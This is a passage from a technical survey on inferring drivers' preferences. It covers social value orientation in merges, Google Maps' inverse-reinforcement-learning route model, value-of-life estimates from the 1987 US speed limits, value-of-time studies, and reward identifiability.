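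In the US-101 study, Huang and colleagues used a simpler measure of inconvenience, an interaction feature that captures forced braking, including by cars further back that have to brake in turn. Removing it raised the average test error by 6% with personal weights (from 2.07 to 2.20 m) and by 27% with shared weights (from 2.68 to 3.41 m). The increase may have been smaller with personal weights because the remaining weights could adjust to each driver's own minute of traffic, much of which reappeared in the test segments.

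The feature's contribution looks smaller when measured by likelihood. On the segments used for fitting, removing it lowered the average log-likelihood by 0.083 with personal weights and 0.063 with shared ones, so the feature made a recorded trajectory only about 9% and 7% more probable, respectively.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists have their own measure of concern for others, called social value orientation. In the laboratory, they ask people to divide rewards between themselves and someone else, and express the result as an angle. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, published in 2019, estimated this angle from driving. A driver with angle $\varphi$ maximises

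$$g = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

At 0° the driver is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45° the driver counts both rewards equally, which psychologists call prosocial, and at 90° the driver counts only the other person's. At −45° the driver is competitive and tries to gain more than the other person.

Suppose a driver on the motorway can either open a gap for a car on the slip road, which gives a reward of 6 to themselves and 9 to the other driver, or close the gap, which gives 8 and 3. An egoistic driver closes it, since 8 is more than 6. A prosocial driver opens it, since they value opening at $0.71 \times (6 + 9) = 10.6$ and closing at $0.71 \times (8 + 3) = 7.8$. Opening the gap reduces the driver's own reward by 2 and increases the other driver's by 6, so a driver is indifferent when $\tan\varphi = 2/6$, at about 18°. The trade-off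 is $\tan\varphi$, which is how much of their own reward a driver will give up for one unit of someone else's.

The angle depends on units, as do the weights on rescaled features. Measuring the other driver's rewards in units half as large would lower the threshold to 9° without any change in behaviour, so an angle alone is weak grounds for calling a driver prosocial.

Schwarting and colleagues first learned the reward functions from NGSIM data. For each candidate angle, they predicted what both drivers would do if each responded as well as possible to the other, and chose the angle whose prediction was closest to the real trajectory. They tested this on 92 merges from the slip road on US Highway 101. The baseline model treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. The table gives the mean squared error in position relative to that baseline.

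| Model | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Other cars as obstacles | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to each other, all egoistic | 0.947 |
| One best-fitting angle per driver and merge | 0.821 |
| Angle updated during the merge | 0.753 |

This is the source of the paper's headline figure, a 25% reduction in error from the baseline. Part of that reduction comes simply from letting drivers respond to each other. The model with the updated angle has 20% less error than the egoistic version of the same model. Because these errors are squared, the typical distance between prediction and reality falls by less, about 13% from the baseline.

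Letting the angle change during the merge gave the best predictions, but this is a problem if the angle is supposed to measure a person's values. In the paper's main example, the estimate for a driver on the motorway starts out egoistic, when the driver leaves no room for the merging car. About three seconds later the driver drops back and the estimate becomes more prosocial. Once the other car is in, the driver closes the gap and the estimate becomes egoistic again. A person's regard for others seems unlikely to change twice in a few seconds, so the angle is probably tracking the manoeuvre.

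The same doubt applies to the finding that merging drivers are more competitive than the others (p < 0.002). A merging driver has to push in before the lane ends. The other drivers also joined the motorway from a slip road, so they would presumably have looked more competitive when they were merging.

A single angle also cannot represent how much a driver cares about themselves or others. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that the angle therefore does not distinguish selfish drivers from reckless ones, who care little about either. It adds that drivers usually cannot tell where others are trying to go, so they can realistically consider only others' safety and comfort.

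### Self-protection that looks like consideration

Forcing someone to brake is inconvenient for them and dangerous for the driver who does it. Suppose that a driver's reward is

$$R = a \cdot \text{speed} - b \cdot \text{rear risk} - c \cdot \text{forced braking}$$

where $b$ is concern for one's own safety and $c$ is concern for others. If forced braking is always twice the rear risk, the last two terms combine into $-(b + 2c) \cdot \text{rear risk}$. A selfish driver with $b = 6$ and $c = 0$ then drives exactly like one who cares only about others, with $b = 0$ and $c = 3$. Separating them requires situations in which the two features don't rise together, or at least a good measure of rear risk, so that forced braking doesn't have to stand in for it.

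Sun and colleagues include the driver's own safety but measure it only by distance, as did the model that crashed so often in the German motorway test. Their courtesy term, however, reflects how fast another car is approaching, because a driver who approaches faster has to brake harder. The term may therefore have improved the predictions by adding information about danger that the safety feature lacked.

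The US-101 study has a better control. It partly accounts for self-protection with a separate feature for risk from behind, and its interaction feature still improved predictions. But the risk feature is the gap divided by the rear car's speed, which also doesn't account for how fast the gap is closing. If the rear car is 20 metres behind and travelling at 20 m/s, the gap is one second whether the front car is travelling at 20 m/s or 10 m/s. In the second case, the rear car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more to avoid a collision. A purely selfish driver in front would care about this difference, but only the interaction feature in the model responds to it immediately.

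Estimating a driver's social value orientation requires deciding whose reward safety belongs to. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (Zhao, Sun and Wang, 2023) points out that avoiding a collision benefits both drivers. It therefore replaces the other driver's reward with a group reward for keeping the two cars apart, and estimates the angle between this and individual progress. This avoids dividing the benefit of safety arbitrarily between the drivers, but it counts a timid driver with no interest in anyone else as cooperative.

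Their results suggest that traffic law explains much of what such angles measure. They analysed 613 encounters at a junction in Shanghai between drivers turning left and oncoming drivers going straight, who had priority. When the turning driver gave way, the average angle was 11° for the turning drivers and 1° for the oncoming ones, so the drivers whom the law required to wait looked cooperative and those with priority looked selfish.

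Some of the drivers who turned first scored as competitive, at −19° on average. They tended to have more time to spare than those who turned first and scored as cooperative (3.5 seconds against 2.8, p = 0.07), and the final gaps between the cars did not differ significantly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the competitive drivers were signalling that they would not stop. An assertive turn can help the other driver by making clear who is going first, but it lowers the turning driver's score on this measure.

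### Giving way without concern for others

Models of drivers who care only about themselves can also reproduce a good deal of apparent courtesy. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) models nine pairs of people merging in a simulator over 990 trials. Each simulated driver plans for comfort and speed, predicts what the other will do, and changes plan when the risk of a collision exceeds a personal threshold. Traffic rules and customs shift the threshold, but the model leaves out any concern for the other person's interests. It reproduced who went first, the gaps the drivers left, and how they accelerated and braked. The number of collisions was also nearly the same, 29 against 28.

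This shows that human-like merging doesn't require altruism, but we can't conclude that real drivers lack it, especially since the researchers had told the participants to keep their speed and avoid a collision, and neither driver had priority.

Drivers who stop for pedestrians often brake harder than they need to, which looks like a friendly invitation to cross. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, obtained the same behaviour from a simulated driver that values progress, comfort, safety and obeying priority rules. It brakes harder because it expects this to persuade the pedestrian to cross sooner, so that it can get going again. The extra braking disappeared when the simulated driver looked only half a second ahead.

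An experiment could separate concern from self-protection by having people merge in front of a car they know is automated and empty, and then in front of an identical car with someone inside. The danger to the merging driver is the same, but only the second car has an occupant to inconvenience. If drivers left more room for the occupied car, self-protection could not explain the difference, although fear of retaliation still might. Equal gaps would be harder to interpret, because a considerate driver might leave the usual gap for the empty car out of habit.

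An easier test could use existing recordings. Huang and colleagues add up the braking of all the affected cars, but a driver three cars back is unlikely to hit the driver who caused the braking and probably can't tell who it was. A separate weight on the braking of cars further back would therefore be better evidence of concern for others, provided that it improved on predictions that use only the braking of the car immediately behind.

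### Experiments on giving way

The most direct evidence of consideration comes from a car park in Brisbane. In *Indirect Reciprocity and Prosocial Behaviour*, Mujcic and Leibbrandt had an experimenter wait in a side lane and recorded whether passing drivers, who had right of way and no legal duty to stop, let the car out. Of 157 drivers, 14.6% did, and having another car behind them made no significant difference. Self-protection is a poor explanation, because stopping does nothing to prevent a collision from behind, and so is fear of retaliation, because the drivers were strangers who would probably never meet again.

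The drivers' generosity depended heavily on how much they would lose by stopping. Only 4% stopped when the road ahead was clear, compared with 56% when traffic was slow and they had little to lose. An analyst who estimated concern for others from one kind of traffic could therefore badly mispredict behaviour in the other without a good measure of what drivers lose by stopping.

It is less certain whether people give way to impress someone. The University of Queensland's *After you or out of my way?* (2011) reports that about 40% of some 1,000 Brisbane commuters gave up a couple of seconds to let someone in from a side road. The Conversation's *Chivalry alive and well, driver study shows* reports that drivers in that study were twice as likely to stop if they had a passenger. In the car park study, passengers made no difference. Neither study could assign passengers at random, so drivers with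 passengers may differ in other ways from those who drive alone.

Mujcic and Leibbrandt did manipulate one cause of giving way. In a second condition, another experimenter first stopped to let the driver out of a different lane. Of 159 drivers who had just received this favour, 32.1% stopped for the waiting car, more than twice the share in the first condition. In a maximum-entropy model with choice noise set to one, the favour is worth about one unit of reward. The favour may have worked through gratitude or by reminding drivers of a social norm, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

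The favour changed neither what the driver lost by stopping nor what the person waiting gained. A reward function with a fixed weight on other people's interests would therefore predict the same behaviour in both conditions. Drivers' concern for others seems to depend partly on how others have just treated them, and a one-minute motorway recording rarely includes that earlier treatment.

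## Route choice in Google Maps

Drivers also trade time against other concerns when they choose a route, and may take a slower one if it is easier, safer or cheaper. Position records show which of the many possible routes a driver took. A Google Maps project, which builds on the Pittsburgh taxi study, learned from such records. Rawat and Rust describe it as the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning.

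### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues recorded more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving over 12 weeks and divided it into about 13,000 trips. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate, miles of single-lane road and number of hard left turns, and fitted one weight per count, shared by all drivers. On 53% of the test trips, the model's most probable route shared at least 90% of its distance with the route the driver took. The fastest route matched the driver's route this closely on 43% of the trips.

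The 22 weights are easy to interpret because each multiplies something that can be counted on a map. But the weight on left turns combines the wait, the danger and the effort, and the data are not enough to separate them.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper, gave up some of this clarity for accuracy. It added traffic reports, the time of day, and a separate cost for every road segment to capture whatever the map leaves out. The share of test trips with a 90% match rose to 61%, compared with 44% for the fastest route. Some of the gain over the first paper may come from more data, because the companion paper fitted its model to 80% of the trips and the first paper to only 20%. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out that the model can imitate drivers' avoidance of stressful routes without representing stress.

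### From one city to the whole road network

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to a worldwide road graph. The states are about 200 million points in the road network, and the actions are the road segments leading out of them. The demonstrations are trips people made over two weeks with Google Maps navigation switched on, with 110 million used for fitting and 10 million for validation.

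Each destination is a different planning problem, but the reward for driving along a given road is the same in all of them. The researchers therefore learned a reward function instead of a policy, which would have needed a separate entry for every combination of location and destination. Google can then store one number per road segment and answer each request with a fast search for the best route.

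In the largest version of the reward function, a neural network calculates a reward from features that include predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. The model then adds a separate number for each road segment. The network has 144,000 parameters, and the numbers for individual segments make up nearly all of the remaining 360 million.

The full maximum-entropy calculation, which covers every route to the destination, is slow on a map this large. Finding only the best route is much faster but ignores the variation in people's choices. Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, does the first for a limited number of steps, $H$, and the second after that. For each recorded trip, it works as follows:

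1. Find the best route to the destination from every point $s$ under the current reward function, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The total reward of that route is $v_0(s)$.
2. Update these values $H$ times to take account of alternative routes. If $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking road $a$ from $s$, and $s'$ is where that road leads, the update is
$$v_h(s) = \log \sum_a e^{\,r(s,a) + v_{h-1}(s')}$$
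3. Give each road out of $s$ a probability proportional to $e^{\,r(s,a) + v_{H-1}(s')}$.
4. Starting from each point on the recorded trip, follow these probabilities for $H$ steps and then take the best route to the destination. Add up the expected uses of each road segment.
5. Repeat the count with the driver's actual next segment as the first step.
6. Adjust the parameters to raise the reward of segments that have a higher count in step 5 than in step 4, and to lower the reward of those with a lower count.

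Suppose a driver goes straight on at a junction where the model gives that choice a probability of 30%. The segment straight ahead counts as 1 in step 5 and 0.3 in step 4, and the difference of 0.7 raises its reward. This is the same rule of observed minus expected features, except that the comparison restarts at each point along the trip.

$H$ affects how the model divides traffic among routes. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn, $H = 1$ gives half of the traffic to the third. If the other two separate at the next junction, $H = 2$ gives each route a third of the traffic, like the full maximum-entropy model. Barnes and colleagues got the best accuracy with $H = 10$, which also made training 70% faster than with the full model. They suggest that people may compare nearby options carefully and approximate the rest. But $H = 10$ matched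 50.3% of car trips and the full model matched 50.1%, a difference too small to be much evidence about how people plan.

### What improved by 16 to 24%

The headline figures are relative increases in the share of recorded trips that exactly match the model's best route. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) calls this share the route match rate. The baseline is the existing Google Maps method, which takes predicted travel time and adds hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

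For car trips worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, an increase of 6.8 percentage points, or about 16%. About half of car trips still did not match. The 24% increase is for two-wheelers such as scooters and mopeds, whose match rate rose from about 45% to 56%. Both the paper and Google's announcement describe the whole 16–24% range as a global improvement, but the researchers had no worldwide data for two-wheelers and tested them only in nine metropolitan areas.

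An exact match is a strict test because one different side street makes a route count as wrong. The average overlap between the predicted and recorded car routes rose by less, from 69% to 72%. Neither measure shows whether drivers arrived sooner or were happier with their routes. Barnes reports that live experiments with Google Maps users also went well, but gives no figures.

The researchers tried several reward functions in the nine metropolitan areas. All the learned ones in the table use the new algorithm and start from the existing Google Maps method.

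| Reward function | Car trips matched | Two-wheeler trips matched |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| A separate number for each segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and separate numbers | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For both kinds of vehicle, the separate numbers alone give 86% of the full model's gain over the Google Maps baseline. The learned weights, which are the most similar in kind to the taxi drivers' 22 weights, give 37% of that gain for cars and 43% for two-wheelers. The model can therefore get most of its improvement without learning anything general about how people value time, distance or road type.

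The better algorithm contributed little. With the same reward function, it matched 0.23 percentage points more car trips (p = 0.051) and 0.18 points more two-wheeler trips (p = 0.122) than the best older algorithm. The paper calls both differences significant, but neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05. It does note that the test is conservative, because all the models were evaluated on the same trips.

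The researchers separated the fitting and validation trips by date, so the same commuter's journey could appear in both sets. This is reasonable for an app that will serve the same commuters next week, but a number attached to one road can predict a popular commute without containing anything that would apply to another road. The match rate is also a poor measure of the probabilities that the model assigns. The average negative log-likelihood for car trips, where lower is better, was 26.7 with only a separate number for each road, compared with 3.9 for the learned weights and 2.9 for the full model.

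### A reward for every road

A reward function can predict routes well and still not provide a readable trade-off. Suppose that the cost of a road segment is

$$\text{cost} = \text{seconds} + p \times \text{metres climbed} + d$$

where $p$ is the price of climbing one metre and $d$ is a separate number for that segment. Take a road that lasts 60 seconds and climbs 10 metres. With $p = 2$ and $d = 0$, it costs 80 seconds. With $p = 0$ and $d = 20$, it also costs 80. If every segment has its own $d$, the same substitution works on the whole map, so any price of climbing can produce exactly the same routes. The data alone cannot say whether drivers dislike hills or happen to dislike each of the roads that climb one.

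The Google model limits this freedom with a penalty that keeps most of the separate numbers near zero, so patterns that many roads share should mostly end up in the feature-based part of the reward. However, the division between the two parts depends partly on how strong a penalty the researchers chose. It may also depend on the hand-tuned values from which training began, because the fitted reward can stay close to them where the trips provide little information.

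Removing the separate numbers would not produce a single exchange rate between time and distance, because a neural network may penalise an extra kilometre heavily on one kind of road and lightly on another. An analyst could calculate the rate for each road, but would still need to show that these rates describe drivers' preferences.

Some of the largest rewards the model learned for individual road segments clearly correct errors in the map, which is useful to drivers but doesn't show what they value. In Nottingham, Google's map marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is almost never closed. The existing method sent drivers on a long, narrow detour, and the model learned a large positive reward that corrects the mistake. In Spokane, it learned a large negative reward for a segment that the map wrongly showed as drivable. Barnes and colleagues found the Spokane case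 and the other examples in their appendix by looking for the largest segment-specific rewards in each region.

Missing traffic information can have a similar effect. The model's travel times are estimated from historical traffic, but drivers can respond to jams they see or hear about. If many drivers avoid a road because of roadworks during the two weeks of recording, the model can fit this only by making the road itself less attractive.

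Rawat and Rust write that the trips revealed trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Barnes and colleagues mention these as things travellers consider, but they do not publish a weight for any of them, and hills, safety and scenery are not among the features they name. They discuss identifiability only briefly, noting in a footnote that the trips do not determine a unique reward function. In the section on limitations, they add that the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences, because some recorded routes are poor.

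Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) state the problem more fully in their review of the field, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. They warn that the raw outputs of a neural reward function are not economic values. They argue that weights on time and money can give a value of time only if the analyst fixes the scale of the reward and nothing outside the model influences both the features and the choice. A driver may avoid a toll road to save money, to drop off a child on the way, or because they don't know about the road. A flexible reward function can absorb all of these explanations.

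Tran and colleagues recommend testing whether a learned reward still works in other places and after changes such as a new toll or a road closure. Barnes and colleagues tested their regional models outside their training regions, and accuracy fell. They interpret this as evidence of local preferences, but local map errors and traffic conditions could produce the same result. Outside researchers cannot easily investigate further because Google keeps the trips private to protect its users.

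According to *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2025), most transport studies that combine inverse reinforcement learning with neural networks have also focused more on prediction than on interpretation.

### Routes the app had already suggested

All the Google trips come from people who had navigation switched on, so the app had already suggested a route to each of them. Suppose two routes are equally attractive and the app always suggests route A. If 60% of drivers follow the suggestion without thinking and the rest split evenly, 80% will take A. A maximum-entropy model with choice noise set to one will give A a reward $\log(80/20) \approx 1.4$ units higher than B, although no driver prefers A.

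The suggestions can differ considerably from what people want. For *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students which of seven routes they would take on a familiar journey under six conditions, such as rush hour or after snow. At most two students chose the route Google Maps recommended at the time. If the students had been driving with navigation on, some would probably have taken that route anyway, and the recordings would have made it look more popular than it was.

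This could bias the match rate in either direction. The baseline may have an advantage because it resembles the method that produced the suggestions. But some of the new model's gain may come from learning other patterns in the app's suggestions, such as avoiding certain roads. The limitations section of the Google paper does not mention the influence of earlier suggestions.

Varying the suggestions at random would help separate advice from preference. In the example, 80% of drivers take A when the app suggests it, and 20% take A when the app suggests B. The 60-percentage-point difference is the share who follow the app's advice. Half of the remaining 40% take A, so those who choose for themselves are indifferent. The calculation assumes that followers and non-followers have the same preferences. Google's live experiments may have created variation of this kind, but the published results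 do not include preference estimates based on it.

Tran and colleagues briefly list selection by the platform among the things that a learned reward can absorb. Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*, model compliance directly for evacuations. They point out that a trip gives no evidence of whether the traveller followed the advice when the suggested route is the one they would have taken anyway. Their method learns compliance from the other cases, but it assumes that the planner already knows each traveller's default route, which in the basic version is the fastest route on empty roads. That assumption may be acceptable in an evacuation, but the method cannot be used unchanged on the Google trips, because there the analyst wants to discover which route people would choose without advice.

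## Speed, time and the risk of death

The motorway studies could not estimate how much drivers would give up to avoid a crash, because their recordings contained hardly any crashes. Economists have turned to accident statistics, which cover thousands of deaths, to estimate the value of a statistical life, the amount of money people will give up per death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $15 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $1.5 million to prevent one expected death. The figure does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person.

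### The speed limits of 1987

In 1974, the US Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph to save fuel. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates only. Forty states did so immediately and seven kept the old limit. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) used these decisions to estimate how much saved travel time a state would accept in return for one more death.

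Ashenfelter and Greenstone had complete data for 21 of the forty states that raised the limit. They compared rural interstates in these states with rural interstates in the seven states that kept 55 mph, and with urban interstates and other main rural roads, where the limit could not rise. Although the limit went up by 10 mph, they estimate that average speed rose by only 2.5 mph, or 4%. The death rate rose by roughly 35%.

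Their companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), gives the figures needed to turn this into a price. On rural interstates in the adopting states between 1982 and 1986, there was one death for every 1.18 million hours of travel:

$$\frac{6.122 \text{ billion hours}}{5{,}187 \text{ deaths}} \approx 1.18 \text{ million hours per death}$$

With the distance driven held constant, 10% more deaths went with about 1.06% less travel time (the middle of two estimates, 0.99% and 1.13%). Each additional death therefore saved about 10.6% of 1.18 million hours. Valued at the average wage of $12.33 an hour, this comes to

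$$0.106 \times 1.18 \text{ million} \approx 125{,}000 \text{ hours}, \qquad 125{,}000 \times \$12.33 \approx \$1.54 \text{ million}$$

in 1997 dollars. The time saved per death amounts to about 14 years, spread over a great many journeys in portions of a few minutes. Ashenfelter and Greenstone put the sampling error at around a third of the dollar figure.

Estimates for single states are far less reliable. They run from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, but the underlying relationship between deaths and travel time did not differ significantly among the 21 states (p = 0.24). That relationship was statistically significant in only three states. If researchers had studied each state separately and journals had published only those three results, the average published value would have been $2.31 million, compared with $1.14 million for all 21. Ashenfelter and Greenstone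 suspect that this kind of selection inflates other published values of a statistical life.

### Why a change in the law helps

Ashenfelter and Greenstone got a very different result from the same data when they simply related travel time to deaths, without using the change in the law. They found almost no connection, and the implied value of the time saved per death was between −$0.01 million and $0.04 million. They attribute this to drivers slowing down when a road is dangerous.

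Suppose each extra mile per hour raises deaths by 10%, and rain raises them by 50% at any given speed. On dry days people drive at 65 mph. In the rain they slow to 61, which cuts deaths by about a third and almost exactly cancels the effect of the rain. Someone with records of speeds and deaths, but not the weather, would see nearly the same number of deaths at 61 mph as at 65 and might conclude that speed is harmless. A new limit that made everyone drive 2 mph faster, wet or dry, would raise deaths by 21% and show that this conclusion was wrong.

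The new limit can serve this purpose because it was a natural experiment, as economists call it, that changed speeds for reasons unrelated to the weather or the state of the road. The comparison roads account for many of the other influences on deaths, since a hard winter in Iowa also affects Iowa's urban interstates, and safer cars reduce deaths in every state. But something else could still have changed at the same time on rural interstates alone, and only in the states that raised the limit.

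A 35% rise in deaths is large for a 4% rise in average speed. If the higher speed alone caused it, deaths would grow with nearly the eighth power of average speed. The new limit may also have made roads more dangerous in other ways, for instance by widening the differences in speed between vehicles. These other effects would not change the trade-off a state accepted between time and deaths, which counts every death the new limit caused. But they would matter to anyone using the 35% figure to calculate how much danger a single driver adds by going 2.5 mph faster.

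A natural experiment of this kind measures how many hours are saved for each additional death. The studies of recorded trajectories had to supply the equivalent information themselves, for example by simulating how other cars would have reacted to a manoeuvre nobody made. But this rate alone does not give the weight placed on survival, which has to be inferred from somebody's decision to accept the trade-off.

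### Whose trade-off it is

The state made the decision here. A state that accepts $1.54 million worth of time per death must value a life at no more than that, but it might have accepted far less. The estimate is therefore an upper bound, just as one driver's decision to pull out shows only that the extra speed was worth at least the extra risk. For the seven states that refused, the same reasoning gives a lower bound, but nobody can observe how many hours per death the higher limit would have saved them. Ashenfelter and Greenstone also tried to estimate the value itself from the differences between states that did and did not raise the limit. The results were mostly below $1.54 million and very imprecise.

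Treating the bound as a fact about people's preferences means assuming that legislators knew the consequences and wanted what a typical voter wanted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find both assumptions plausible, because a widely circulated 1984 report had described the effects of higher limits on speeds and deaths, and no state later went back to 55 mph. The fact that no state went back is rather weak evidence. According to Princeton University's summary of the research, the rise of up to 35% takes into account a general decline in road deaths, so voters may never have noticed that anything had got worse.

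van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, studied the same change in California, Oregon and Washington, comparing similar roads within each state. He also counted injuries, fuel and the effects of exhaust fumes on people living nearby, and separated the costs that fall on the driver from those that fall on others. The table gives the highest value of a statistical life at which going faster would still have been worthwhile, in 2006 dollars.

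| Whose costs, and which ones | Highest value of a life |
|---|---|
| Society: deaths in crashes only | $5.08 million |
| Society: also injuries, damage, fuel, climate, and fetal and infant health | $1.96 million |
| Society: also adult health | $0.87 million |
| The individual driver's own costs | $6.02 million |

The US Environmental Protection Agency's official value of a life was about $7.4 million in the same dollars. A driver gets all the time saved but bears only part of the harm. In a two-car crash, for example, about half of the harm falls on the other vehicle. Someone who valued their own life at $4 million would therefore have gained by driving faster, while a government that valued every life at that amount and counted all the costs should have kept the limit at 55 mph. Van Benthem suggests that states may have followed the private wishes of their voters, many of whom lived in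 cities and did not breathe the fumes from rural motorways.

The same decision by the states implies a maximum value of a life that falls by more than 80% from the first row to the third, as the calculation includes more costs.

### What drivers pay for time

All of these figures depend on the value of an hour of travel. Ashenfelter and Greenstone used the average wage. If people value an hour of travel at half their wage, the bound falls from $1.54 million to $0.77 million. Counting passengers raises the bound. Van Benthem adjusts the $1.54 million estimate for inflation and for an average of 1.7 people per vehicle to get $3.28 million.

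A driver's choice of speed cannot settle the matter by itself. At the speed that suits a driver best, the benefit of going slightly faster equals its cost:

$$w \times \text{time saved} = \text{extra fuel cost} + V \times \text{extra risk of death}$$

Here $w$ is the value of an hour and $V$ is the value the driver puts on survival. This is one equation with two unknowns. The speed-limit study took $w$ from wages and solved for $V$. *Value of time* (Wolff, 2014) instead took the cost of crashes from outside sources and solved for $w$.

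Wolff used hourly speeds from 2005 to 2008 at four straight, flat and mostly empty stretches of rural highway in Washington State. When petrol cost a dollar more per gallon, drivers went 0.27 mph slower. For a driver covering 70.82 miles at 70.82 mph, this adds 13.8 seconds to an hour's journey. With an average of 1.2 people in the car, that makes 16.5 seconds of people's time. The car uses 0.0115 gallons less, worth 4.6 cents at $4 a gallon:

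$$\frac{\$0.046}{16.5 \text{ seconds}} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \approx \$10 \text{ an hour}$$

Driving slower also reduces the risk of a crash, which adds $1.50 to the estimate, and the risk of a speeding ticket, which adds $1.17. The resulting estimates range from $10.02 to $12.70 an hour, or 45–63% of the gross wage.

This figure depends little on the measured slowdown. Had drivers slowed by 0.54 mph instead, both the fuel saved and the time lost would have roughly doubled, and the answer would still be about $10. The price of petrol matters much more, and at $3 a gallon the same calculation gives $7.50. The estimate therefore rests mainly on the assumption that drivers had already found the speed that minimises their costs. Wolff doubts that many drivers work out that speed in their heads, and thinks it more likely that high prices make people more attentive to fuel.

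Speed limits complicate this method because a driver who would like to go much faster than the limit may not respond to fuel prices. Hagedorn, Kösters and colleagues (2023), in *No Need for Speed*, avoided this problem by using data from German motorways, collected at 43 measuring stations on sections without a limit and seven on sections with one. A 10% rise in fuel prices lowered speeds by about 0.47% where there was no limit and 0.33% where there was one. They estimate the value of time on the unrestricted sections at €20.71 an hour, or 83% of the gross wage. They use Wolff's method, so this estimate also assumes that drivers choose their speed well.

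*The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) reports field experiments on the ride-hailing service Lyft that randomly varied waiting times and prices, so neither could depend on the weather or on who was travelling. Passengers valued their time at about $19 an hour, or 75% of the average after-tax wage. The University of Chicago's *For Lyft users, time is money* reports that they valued an hour 50% more during rush hour than at quieter times. The $19 figure may not apply to motorists, because waiting a few minutes for a car is different from driving one. But the variation over the day is a reason to doubt that a driver places one fixed weight on time.

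### Beliefs that look like preferences

Every estimate so far multiplies a driver's or a state's weight on death by the true risk. People act on the risk they perceive, which may differ.

Suppose two drivers are deciding whether to go faster on a trip. Speeding up would save each of them six minutes, which they both value at $2, and would add a one-in-a-million risk of death. The first driver knows the risk and values survival at $1.5 million, so the expected loss is $1.50. The second values survival at $6 million but believes the risk is only one in four million. By that estimate the expected loss is also $1.50, so both drivers speed up.

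In general, behaviour depends on the product $\hat{p} \times b$, where $\hat{p}$ is the perceived probability of a crash and $b$ the weight on avoiding one. An analyst who assumes that drivers know the true probability $p$ will infer

$$b_{\text{inferred}} = b \times \frac{\hat{p}}{p}$$

For the second driver, this is a quarter of the true weight. If that driver underestimates every risk by the same factor, the two will choose the same speed on every road, and no recording of their driving, however long, can distinguish them. Their speeds would differ only if the second driver's beliefs changed. If told the true risk, that driver would compare $2 with $6 and slow down, while the first would not change speed.

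A change in the speed limit doesn't remove this difficulty, because it lets researchers measure the actual effect on deaths but not the effect anyone expected. Van Benthem notes that official documents hardly ever mentioned pollution or its health effects, and that much of the scientific evidence did not exist in 1987. A legislature that had never heard of the danger would have passed the same law as one that knew and did not care. The $0.87 million figure therefore helps in judging whether the decision was a good one, but it is weak evidence of how much the states valued their residents' lives.

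If Ashenfelter and Greenstone are right about why speeds and deaths appear unrelated in the raw data, drivers recognise hazardous conditions and slow down for them. This is some evidence that drivers can tell more dangerous conditions from less dangerous ones. It does not show that they know how large the risks are, because drivers who believed every risk to be a quarter of its true size would also slow down in the rain.

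*The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior* (Tscharaktschiew, 2016) describes research showing that many drivers also overestimate the time they save by speeding, and therefore drive faster than is good for them by their own standards. The mistake is easy to make because the same increase in speed saves less time at higher speeds. Over 20 km, going from 50 to 60 km/h saves four minutes, but going from 120 to 130 km/h saves only 46 seconds. Someone who expected every extra 10 km/h to save four minutes would overestimate the gain at motorway speeds by a factor of about five.

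The two errors compound. If drivers believe that speeding saves twice as much time as it does and carries half the risk, an analyst who knows what an hour is worth to them will estimate their value of survival at a quarter of its true level. Mistaken beliefs about fuel similarly distort estimates of the value of time, since drivers who underestimate how much petrol speeding uses will seem willing to pay more for each minute saved than they think they are paying. Wolff therefore has to assume that drivers know speeding uses extra fuel, and cites a 2007 survey in which 73% said high prices had made them drive more slowly and accelerate more smoothly.

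An experiment could test for such mistakes by showing a random half of drivers how many seconds they are saving by driving at their current speed instead of the limit. Drivers who already judged this correctly would have no reason to change. If the informed group slowed down, part of their apparently high value of time would have been a misjudgement of the time saved, though some drivers might slow down only because the display drew attention to their speed.

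## Why different weights can produce the same driving

Mistaken beliefs about risk can mislead an analyst about a driver's preferences. But many reward functions would fit the driving equally well even if the driver and the analyst both knew the true transition model, and the analyst also knew how far ahead the driver plans and had unlimited recordings. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows this and identifies exactly which reward functions fit. Some of the differences between them are harmless, but others lead to very different predictions when the weather changes.

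### Scale and choice noise

When actions have consequences later on, a driver's choice depends on the long-run value of each action, written $Q$. This is the reward the action brings at once plus the value $V$ of the state it leads to:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, E[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\sigma}$$

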